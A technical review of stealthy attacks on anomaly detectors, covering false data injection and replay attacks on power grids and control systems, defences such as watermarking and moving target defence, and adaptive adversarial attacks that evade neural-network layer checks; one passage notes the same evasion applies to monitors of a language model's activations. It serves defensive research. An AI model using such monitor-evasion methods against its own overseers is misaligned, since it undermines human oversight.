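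Attackers who cannot choose which meters to compromise need many more of them than attackers who can. With 30% of the meters picked at random, an exact attack was possible about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid.

These attacks would be difficult to carry out in practice. A grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and up-to-date information is normally available only in the control centre. Many meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice something wrong. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter concluded that the attacks did not pose an immediate threat to real grids.

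### Attacks that hide a growing disturbance

An attacker can also interfere with the process itself, for instance by altering the commands sent to an actuator. As with actuator faults, a check on simultaneous readings cannot detect this, but checks on how readings relate over time are harder to evade. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attack on a linear system escapes every such check only if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation from some other starting state. Such an attack must excite only the system's "zero dynamics", the internal motions that leave the output at zero.

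Consider a system with a measured quantity *y* and an unmeasured quantity *h*, in which the attacker adds *a* to the command:

*h*(*k* + 1) = 0.8*h*(*k*) − 0.4*a*(*k*)

*y*(*k* + 1) = 0.5*y*(*k*) + *h*(*k*) + *a*(*k*)

Without an attack, any disturbance dies away. If the attacker always sets *a*(*k*) = −*h*(*k*), the last two terms of the second equation cancel and *y* stays at zero. But the first equation becomes *h*(*k* + 1) = 1.2*h*(*k*), so the unmeasured quantity grows by 20% at every step.

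The attacker can calculate the whole sequence in advance, without reading any sensor. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, give its general form:

*a*(*k*) = *gν*ᵏ

where *ν* is a number called a zero of the system and *g* is the matching direction. In the example, *ν* is 1.2. If the size of *ν* were below 1, the attack would fade away and do little harm, so the method is dangerous only for systems that have a zero larger than 1.

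The attack leaves a small trace when it begins, because *h* starts at zero and the sequence *a*(*k*) = −0.01 × 1.2ᵏ would keep *y* at exactly zero only if *h* started at 0.01. *y* therefore moves by up to 0.013 before returning towards zero, which is easy to miss in a noisy signal. After 50 steps, *h* has reached about 91. If the attacker starts with a signal ten times smaller, the trace is also ten times smaller, and the same damage takes only about 13 more steps.

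Teixeira and colleagues note that this attack requires a perfect model of the process, but later papers describe attacks with weaker requirements. *A Zero-stealthy Attack for Sampled-data Control Systems via Input Redundancy* (2018) describes an attack on systems that update their commands more often than they read their sensors. The attacker disturbs the process between readings and returns the output to normal in time for each one, so the attack leaves no initial trace and doesn't need a zero larger than 1. Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi discuss a version that needs only an approximate model in *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025).

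Behnia and colleagues detect that version by checking the command instead of the output. Their monitor feeds the measured output into a model of the process and its controller, then compares the command the model produces with the one that reaches the real process. Under attack, the difference approaches the attacker's signal. Lesi and colleagues' second model, which detected false steering commands, works in much the same way. Both methods work only if the attacker has not altered the measurement of the command. Behnia and colleagues tested theirs only in simulations of a four-tank system.

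In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back while disturbing the process. This requires no model of the system. Teixeira and colleagues say that Stuxnet, malware that reportedly disrupted an industrial control system, had the means to record and alter such data. If the attacker cannot replace every sensor's readings, the disturbance must also not show in the readings from the remaining sensors.

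### Protecting some of the meters

One defence is to secure some meters so that an attacker cannot alter them. The entries of *Hc* for those meters must then be zero. If the secured meters determine the whole state, the only solution is *c* = 0, so no exact attack is possible.

With three flow meters, protecting the first two is enough, but protecting only the third lets the attacker add (1, −1, 0) to the readings, which makes one pipe appear to carry more and the other less while the total stays the same. Complete protection requires at least as many secure meters as there are unknowns, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest test grid. Protecting fewer can still force the attacker to alter more of the others. Even with complete protection, small errors can go undetected if they stay below the alarm threshold.

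### Watermarking the commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence against replay attacks that engineers now call physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the monitor checks that the readings respond to it. A recording contains the response to an old watermark instead of the current one.

For example, suppose a reading follows

*y*(*k* + 1) = 0.5*y*(*k*) + *w*(*k*) + noise

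where *w* is the watermark. The monitor knows *w* and predicts 0.5*y*(*k*) + *w*(*k*), so the normal residual is just the noise. During a replay, the residual is the noise plus the old watermark minus the new one. If the noise and the watermark each have a variance of 1, the residual's variance rises from 1 to 3. Without a watermark it would have stayed at 1, and the monitor would have noticed nothing.

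However, the watermark disturbs the process, and in this example it doubles the variance of *y*. A watermark half as large increases that variance by only 25%, but the residual's variance during a replay is then 1.5 instead of 3, so the monitor needs more readings to detect the attack. In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018) calculate the best compromise and give a procedure for systems whose parameters are unknown. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the method to nonlinear systems.

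Some systems can detect a replay attack without a watermark. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that if the monitor's own calculations are unstable when it receives replayed data, its residual eventually grows without limit and reveals the attack. An ordinary chi-squared test can be useless when those calculations are stable.

Watermarking does not detect false data injection, because an attacker who adds *Hc* to the real readings leaves the response to the watermark intact. It is effective against replay because a replay discards the current readings, which contain that response. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, for linear systems, no added test signal can expose an otherwise undetectable attack, even if the attacker does not know the signal.

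### Coding the readings

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, propose disguising the readings instead. The sensors multiply their readings by a secret matrix before sending them, and the receiver reverses the operation. If an attacker adds *a* to the coded message, decoding turns *a* into a different error, which may no longer have the form *Hc*.

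Suppose the secret code reverses the sign of the third flow meter's reading. The sensors send (2, 3, −5), and the attacker, unaware of the code, adds (1, 0, 1) to get (3, 3, −4). The receiver decodes this as (3, 3, 4), and the residual is 2.

Some codes don't expose the attack. If the code swapped the first two readings, the sensors would send (3, 2, 5) and the attacker would turn this into (4, 2, 6). The receiver would decode it as (2, 4, 6), for which the residual is 0. The attack would go undetected, although it would change the second flow instead of the first. Miao and colleagues therefore give conditions that a code must satisfy and a way to compute one that does.

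Their method protects only the communication link. They assume the readings are correct before coding, so the method does not help if someone tampers with the meter itself. An attacker who observes the coded readings and the commands for long enough may also be able to estimate the matrix, so the system has to keep changing it. Coding every reading this way takes less computation than full encryption.

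### Changing the system

An operator can also change *H* so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date, which engineers call moving target defence. In a power grid, special devices can do this by altering a line's admittance, which determines how much power flows along the line for a given difference in voltage angle.

In the flow-meter example, a small change may not be enough to expose an attack. Suppose the operator secretly diverts 10% of the first pipe's flow before the junction and changes the check to 0.9*z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃. An attacker who still adds (1, 0, 1) now produces a residual of −0.1, which the noise would usually hide. An attacker who knows which pipe the operator changed, but not by how much, can instead fake the flow in the other pipe by adding (0, 1, 1), which leaves the residual at exactly 0.

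*Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid* (Sun, Esnaola and Poor, 2024) proves that the same approach works in power grids. The flow along a line is its admittance multiplied by the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. If the attacker shifts both angles by the same amount, the flow does not change, whatever admittance the operator sets. The attacker therefore needs only the original *H* and a list of the lines whose admittance the operator can alter.

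To block this attack, the protected lines must connect every bus to every other, directly or through other buses. The attacker would then have to shift all the angles equally, which is impossible because the estimate keeps the angle at one reference bus fixed. A network of *n* buses needs at least *n* − 1 protected lines, which was between 63% and 73% of all lines in the test grids. When Sun and colleagues chose the lines at random, the attack was always possible with fewer than 40% protected.

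This condition rules out the attack they constructed, but not necessarily every other attack. They also assumed that the attacker could not observe the changes to the admittances. If the attacker learned the new *H*, the original false data injection attack would work again.

### Attacks with too little noise

The original attack requires a model of the grid, but attackers can also train a neural network on past readings and use it to generate false ones. Liu, Wu and Liu reported in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (October 2026) that such readings can fit the grid's equations too well.

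A network trained to minimise squared error learns the predictable part of a meter's readings and leaves out most of the noise. If the readings vary randomly around 5, for example, the network does best by predicting 5 every time. When an attacker substitutes these predictions for the real readings, the residual is unusually small, and an alarm with only an upper threshold does not go off.

Liu, Wu and Liu measured the residual with *J* = *r*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*r*, where *Σ* contains the variances of the meter noise. As in the earlier chi-squared test, *J* should on average equal the number of independent relations, which was 41 in their 14-bus grid and 356 in their 118-bus grid. Although zero is the most likely value for any single residual, 41 residuals are unlikely to all be close to zero at once by chance. Their two-sided test therefore raises an alarm if *J* is in the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5%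 of values from normal operation.

The experiments used 8,000 simulated snapshots of each grid, generated with the full nonlinear equations, electricity demand records from Texas and random meter noise of 1%. Of these, 5,600 normal snapshots were used to train the attacks, 1,200 to set the thresholds and 1,200 for testing. One attack fills in a full set of readings from a few of them, another rebuilds the readings with an autoencoder, and the third generates them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other.

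| Grid and attack | Median *J*, normal | Median *J*, attack | Detected, upper threshold only | Detected, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, completion | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14-bus, autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14-bus, GAN | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118-bus, completion | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
| 118-bus, autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
| 118-bus, GAN | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

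Both tests had a false alarm rate of 4% to 5%, so the improvement did not come from raising more alarms. Three standard outlier detectors applied to the full list of residuals detected at most 6% of attacks, because they flag values far from the normal ones and the attacks' residuals were unusually close to the centre.

The two-sided test's detection rate for the autoencoder attack on the 14-bus grid fell to between 70% and 88% when the meter noise was not normally distributed or was correlated between meters. A classifier trained on 100 normal and 100 attacked readings, all labelled, still detected about 99% of the attacks, but its false alarm rate was between 6% and 10%.

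The two-sided test catches only attackers who replace the real readings with synthetic ones that lack noise. It misses an attacker who adds *Hc* to the real readings, because the residual keeps its normal noise.

Such attackers might stop training their network early, while its errors are still large enough to resemble noise. This did not work reliably in the 14-bus grid because *J* varied too much between readings. Even at the best stopping point, only 39% of the autoencoder's attacks and 34% of the completion network's fell within the normal range.

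Adding artificial noise to the finished readings would probably work better. Liu, Wu and Liu leave this possibility to future research. An attacker with past readings could estimate each meter's noise from the differences between those readings and the network's predictions. On the 118-bus grid, independent noise of the right strength would raise *J* by about 356 on average. That would bring the attack medians from between 8 and 16 to roughly 364 to 372, close to the normal median of 355. On the 14-bus grid, the attacker might need slightly weaker noise, because the network's own errors already add up to 10. Noise that is irregular or shared between meters would be harder to imitate, but the two-sided test also performed worst under those conditions.

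## How attackers defeat checks between layers

Unlike the linear model behind false data injection, the relations fitted between a network's layers usually offer no formula for an error that leaves the residual unchanged, so the attacker has to search for a suitable perturbation. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the task is to find a *δ* for which

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,  label(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*  and  *r*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ *τ*

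Here *ε* limits the size of the perturbation, *r* is the detector's score and *τ* is its alarm threshold. A static attacker ignores the last condition. An adaptive attacker has to meet it, but the score can rise above its clean value as long as it doesn't exceed *τ*, which designers set high enough to let most clean images through. The same problem arises with monitors of a language model's activations, except that the attacker searches over text instead of pixels.

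### What a check costs the attacker

We can solve this problem exactly for the small two-feature network from earlier, whose score is *s* = 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂. The network answers "yes" when *s* is positive, and its two features are equal on clean data. Suppose the attacker starts from (1, 1), where *s* = 1, and wants to get a "no" with the smallest possible change, measured as straight-line distance.

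Without a check, the attacker moves straight to the line where *s* = 0, reaching it at about (0.77, 1.15) after a distance of 1/√13 ≈ 0.28. On this line, *h*₂ is 1.5 times *h*₁, so the features differ by half of *h*₁, which is 5/13 ≈ 0.385 at that point. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever |*h*₂ − *h*₁| exceeds a tolerance *t*. If *t* is below 0.385, the attacker must reduce *h*₁ to 2*t* to avoid the alarm, which makes *h*₂ equal to 3*t*.

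| Tolerance *t* | Nearest successful input | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.3) | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.41 |
| 0.385 or more | (0.77, 1.15) | 0.28 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the attacker must make a change almost four times as large as without the check. The check has no effect at a tolerance of 0.385 or more, because the smallest change that fools the network already satisfies it.

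The variation in clean data determines how small the tolerance can be. If *h*₂ − *h*₁ varies normally around zero on clean inputs with a standard deviation of 0.05, a false positive rate of 5% requires a tolerance of about 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same rate requires a tolerance of 0.39, which gives no protection against this attacker.

The adversarial input (0.5, 1.5) from the earlier example has features that differ by 1, so both versions of the check would still flag it. That input is much further past the boundary than necessary. In a test against static attackers who overshoot like this, both versions would detect every attack, although only one makes an adaptive attack harder.

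An attacker also has more freedom with images. The attacker in the example can adjust only two numbers and must satisfy one relation. An attacker on CIFAR-10 can adjust thousands of numbers and may still have only one score and threshold to satisfy.

### Attacks on hidden features

Attackers can target hidden layers directly, as Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their method, which takes two images of different classes and slightly alters the first so that its activations at a chosen layer are as close as possible to those of the second. When Sabour and colleagues converted the altered image's hidden activations back into pictures, the results resembled the second image. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) distinguishes these "feature adversaries" from "label adversaries", which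 only disrupt the classification.

This matters for layer checks because each layer in a simple chain depends only on the one before. If the altered image matched the second image exactly at layer 5, it would also match it at every later layer. A check that used only layers 5 and up would give it the score of an ordinary clean image, though one that also used layers 1 to 4 might still find a mismatch. The attacker could instead match the second image at an earlier layer, but this is harder, and matching it at the input would mean turning one picture into the other.

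In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached a small detector network to the hidden layers of an image classifier and trained it on clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 90% accurate against static attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

They also tested it against an attacker with access to both networks. This attacker maximises a weighted sum:

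(1 − *σ*) × (classifier's error) + *σ* × (detector's error)

When *σ* was 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. No pixel changed by more than one of its 255 brightness steps.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this detector and nine others in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Their version of Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of their own stronger attacks, which still ignored the detector, at a false positive rate of 28%. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, they evaded the detector completely. The average perturbation grew by only 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals, so this detector resembles the two-feature example with a loose tolerance.

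Two of the other detectors also used hidden activations. One ran a series of statistical tests on the convolutional layers. Carlini and Wagner did not need an adaptive attack against it, because its first test caught only 56% of their static attacks on CIFAR-10 while flagging 40% of clean images. The second measured how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

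The second of these detectors did better on handwritten digits. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner had to increase the average perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough that people may begin to notice the changes. They warned against relying on this dataset, because defences that worked on it often did much worse on CIFAR-10.

### Meeting both conditions at once

An attack that uses a weighted sum depends on the choice of weight. If the detector's weight is too high, the attack may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the label is still correct. If the weight is too low, the attack may produce a very confident wrong label that triggers the alarm. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste", because the attacker has used part of the allowed perturbation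 on a condition that was already met.

They proposed two remedies. The selective version works only towards the unmet condition. The orthogonal version does the same, but moves in a direction that should leave the other condition roughly unchanged. In the two-feature network, for example, lowering both features by the same amount moves the answer towards "no" without changing the difference between them.

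Bryniarski and colleagues tested these attacks on four detectors that no one had yet defeated. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label without triggering an alarm, for the more successful version of the attack in each case.

| What the detector examines | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.01, 50% false positives | Limit 8/255, 5% false positives | Limit 8/255, 50% false positives |
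|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations to a planted pattern | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Activations of dense layers | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Differences between two classifiers' outputs | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

The detectors' designers had reported attack success rates of 13% or less. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the new attacks succeeded every time when the detectors' false positive rate was 5%. Raising that rate to 50% stopped some attacks but also discarded half of all clean images. The result for neighbouring pixels is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler final stage.

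Of the four detectors, the one that reads dense layers is the closest to a layer check. At the smaller limit and 5% false positives, the selective attack succeeded against it 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37%. A designer who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying their method blindly to new defences.

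### Results for Recovery and Logit-layer Testing

Yun and colleagues tested their combined detector on CIFAR-10 against the orthogonal attack and a weighted attack on the detector's final score. The score includes a percentile step that blocks gradients, so they gave the attack a smooth approximation of that step. They also tried a gradient-free attack that made 1,000 queries to the classifier. The table gives system robust accuracy, with ranges across three weights.

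| Attack | Limit | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.01 | 75.40% | 99.58% |
| Orthogonal | 8/255 | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| Weighted | 8/255 | 20.72–23.39% | 68.53–74.83% |
| Weighted, with an adversarially trained classifier | 8/255 | 93.32–93.57% | 96.32–97.30% |
| Queries to the classifier only | 8/255 | 97.62% | 97.85% |

With the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the weighted attack defeated the system that used the ordinary classifier more than three-quarters of the time, even though the detector had high AUCs against static attacks.

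With the largest weight on the detector's score, the results had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across five runs, so an attacker who made several attempts on each image and kept the best would probably succeed more often. Yun and colleagues leave such restarts to future work, along with stronger optimisation, which might also help the attacker. They do not report results for the selective attack.

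The detector still improved on some earlier ones. At a false positive rate of 25%, its robust accuracy under the weighted attack was 44% to 54%, compared with about 19% for both BEYOND and another earlier detector. Under the orthogonal attack, it did better than BEYOND in three of the four settings, but at the smaller limit and a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND did better, with 88.38% against 75.40%.

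Combining Recovery Testing with Logit-layer Testing helped against the orthogonal attack at 8/255, where removing either test lowered robust accuracy from 33.70% to about 17%. But the combination did worse than Recovery Testing alone in the weighted test at 50% false positives. There, Recovery Testing alone had a robust accuracy of 75.56% when the attack targeted it directly, compared with 68.53% for the combined detector and 46.48% for Logit-layer Testing alone.

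The query attack in the last row used the classifier's outputs but never the detector's score. It was therefore a static attack, and the 97.62% is not evidence of resistance to adaptive ones. Yun and colleagues included it to check whether misleading gradients had made the other attacks look weak, but it can reveal misleading gradients only in the classifier. Raising the false positive rate from 5% to 50% caught very few of the attacks missed at 5%, so about nine in ten of those must have scored no higher than the median clean image.

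### What the adversarially trained classifier adds

The 93% result comes from pairing the detector with a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to label attacked images correctly. Yun and colleagues do not say alongside the result how well that classifier resists attack on its own, which readers would need to know to judge how much the detector contributes.

They do report three adversarially trained classifiers in a separate experiment, under what they describe only as an adaptive attack.

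| Robust accuracy of the classifier alone | Share of attacks flagged | Robust accuracy with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 77.44% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 74.57% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 83.08% |

None of these combinations reaches 93%, and the paper does not identify any of the three as the classifier in the earlier test. The table does show that the detector helps, even with the strongest classifier. However, BEYOND also rose from about 19% to 93.20% with an adversarially trained classifier, at a false positive rate of 25%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the classifier rather than the particular detector paired with it.

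The pairing plausibly works because an adversarially trained classifier requires a larger perturbation to change its label, which leaves less of the budget for keeping the detector's score low. The 93% covers only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and adversarial training can reduce the number of such images.

### Whether fooling the classifier disturbs the check

Yun and colleagues give a reason to expect that their detector will be hard to evade. For each of 1,000 successful PGD images, they calculated the direction that most increases the classifier's error and the direction that most reduces the Recovery Testing score. The median cosine between the two was −0.762, where −1 means opposite and 0 means perpendicular, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. Changing one of these images to make the wrong answer more secure therefore tends to raise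 its Recovery Testing score, which makes it more likely to be flagged.

The conflict is even stronger in the two-feature network. When *h*₂ is larger than *h*₁, the direction that lowers *s* fastest and the direction that brings the features together fastest have a cosine of −5/√26 ≈ −0.98. The attacker can still lower *s* by moving perpendicular to the second direction, which leaves the difference between the features unchanged. This achieves a fraction √(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.2 of the change in *s* from the best unrestricted step. For a cosine of −0.762, the fraction is about 0.65, so over a short distance a typical attacker could leave the Recovery Testing score unchanged and still keep about two-thirds of the effect on the classifier.

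The conflict also depends on which images are used to measure it. PGD images are the end point of a static attack, after many steps that ignored the detector. On clean images, where an attack starts, there was almost no conflict, with a median cosine of −0.031 and only 54.2% of the values negative. There was also little conflict with Logit-layer Testing, whose median cosine with the classifier's direction was 0.088 on the PGD images.

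Bryniarski and colleagues had already found that the two directions are often opposed, and designed the orthogonal attack for that situation. Against Yun and colleagues' detector, the weighted attack did better than the orthogonal one, although it does nothing specific to handle the conflict. The conflict probably does make attacks harder, which would help explain why robust accuracy was 75.40% at a limit of 0.01 and 33.70% at 8/255. But it would rule out an attack only if no perturbation within the limit could meet both conditions.

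### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Rejecting a suspicious image looks much easier than working out its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a system accepts a clean image and labels it correctly. Suppose also that for every altered version within a distance *ε*, it either raises an alarm or gives the correct label. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that always gives an answer and resists attacks up to *ε*/2:

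- Run the system on the image. If there is no alarm, use its label.
- If there is an alarm, search all the images within *ε*/2 for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose *ε* = 8/255 and an attacker has changed a photograph of a cat by no more than 4/255. If the system raises an alarm, the search is certain to find an acceptable image, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the altered one. Any image in the search is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. Within that distance the system accepts only images it labels "cat", so the new classifier answers "cat".

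Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The new classifier would be useless in practice, since searching every nearby image would take far too long, but it can help test whether a detector's results are believable. Tramèr argues that a lack of training data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. If a detector's results imply a far better classifier than anyone has built, then either the detector is a breakthrough or it has not yet been tested against a strong enough attack. This is a plausibility argument, because no one has shown that extra computing at the time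 of use cannot make classifiers more robust.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. One of the 12 was NIC, which models how verdicts change between layers. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 implied a robust accuracy of at least 96% for perturbations of up to 2/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 85%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures at 1/255 were 68% and 55%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so the calculation treats those attacks as the worst possible.

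Certified defences, whose guarantees are mathematically proven, match the theory much more closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison guaranteed 39% at a distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector guaranteed 37% and 32% at twice those distances, almost exactly what the theory suggests.

Yun and colleagues' static results also fail this test. With a false positive rate of 5%, their system handled 88.70% of clean images and 99.27% of PGD images correctly at a limit of 8/255. If PGD were the strongest possible attack, the system would be robust on at least 100 − 11.3 − 0.7 = 88% of images, which would imply a classifier that is 88% robust at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. The weighted attack showed that the system was robust on no more than about 22% of images at 8/255.

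The result with an adversarially trained classifier is easier to believe. If that classifier labelled 90% of clean images correctly, then subtracting its mistakes, the 5% false alarms and the successful attacks would leave a robust accuracy of at least 79%, which would only match the best classifier.

The proof requires a measure of perturbation size that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two inputs is never greater than the distance through a third. The usual measures of pixel changes meet this requirement, but adversarial patches are usually measured by area, which does not. The proof therefore does not cover detectors of stickers and patches.

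### Hiding or randomising the check

A designer could try to keep the detector secret. Metzen and colleagues point out that a system often has to show users the classifier's answer but can keep the detector's output internal. This defense, like the secret codes for sensor readings, fails if the attacker can reproduce the secret.

Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew the classifier and the detector's design, but not the detector's trained weights. They split the training data in half, trained a detector like Metzen and colleagues' on each half, and attacked one detector. On handwritten digits, 84% of the resulting images also evaded the other. Making the perturbations 28% larger raised this to 98%. The detector that compared an image with training images was no harder to evade when the attacker had only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender.

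The query attack on Yun and colleagues' system suggests that hiding the detector's existence helps more. But the detector is hard to hide if the system visibly rejects images. An attacker who can submit many images might also learn from the pattern of rejections, which Yun and colleagues did not test.

Randomness puts the attacker at a different disadvantage. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied uses dropout to switch off a different random selection of neurons in each of about 30 runs of the network. It flags the image if the outputs vary too much. This is similar to physical watermarking.

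On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector caught 95% of Carlini and Wagner's static attacks. It still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack. They found that the quantity they were optimising changed too erratically for the search to follow. They then looked for a perturbation that would fool many random versions of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first adaptive attack, the detector would have appeared to resist such attacks.

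Randomness still forced attackers to use larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation had to be about five times larger, although people still could not see it. On handwritten digits, it rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to visible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. The attacker no longer knows exactly which network will process the image, so finding a perturbation is about as hard as attacking an unknown network.

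However, randomness does not help against a perturbation that satisfies every version of the check. In the two-feature network, for example, an attacker who kept the two features equal would never trigger the alarm, even if the monitor chose its tolerance at random for each input.

### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

A detector can also learn from attacks that target it. Metzen and colleagues generated new attacks against the current version of their detector throughout its training. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every choice of *σ*, compared with about 50% for the original detector at the most damaging choices. The detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated was not trained this way.

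Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, applied the same idea with the orthogonal attack. Their study is a more recent test of the training method, though their detectors are not layer checks but separate networks that read the image itself. The researchers used six network designs on three image datasets, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

Before the new training, every detector had an AUC of 100% against PGD. Against the orthogonal and selective attacks, most had an AUC close to 0%, meaning that attacked images nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones. After training, the AUCs against these two attacks were between 94% and 100%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attacks succeeded no more than 6% of the time.

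The results suggest that these attacks did not find the best available perturbations. When Lapid and colleagues tried smaller limits, the attacks generally became more successful, with success rates of up to 17%. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 16/255 can also change them by less, so an ideal attack would never do worse under a larger limit.

Tramèr's test raises the same doubt. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers was 94.21% accurate on clean images, and no attack in the main test got past its detector. If that result holds, the system would be robust on at least 89% of images at a perturbation size of 16/255, after allowing for 5% false alarms. That would imply that a classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255.

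Lapid and colleagues observed that after training, the attacks made little progress beyond the first few steps, which they interpret as a sign of resilience. Another possible explanation, which Metzen and colleagues had suggested for their own detector, is that the inputs that fool the detector become more irregular and harder for gradient methods to find. In that case, an attacker with a better search method could still exploit some of the weaknesses.
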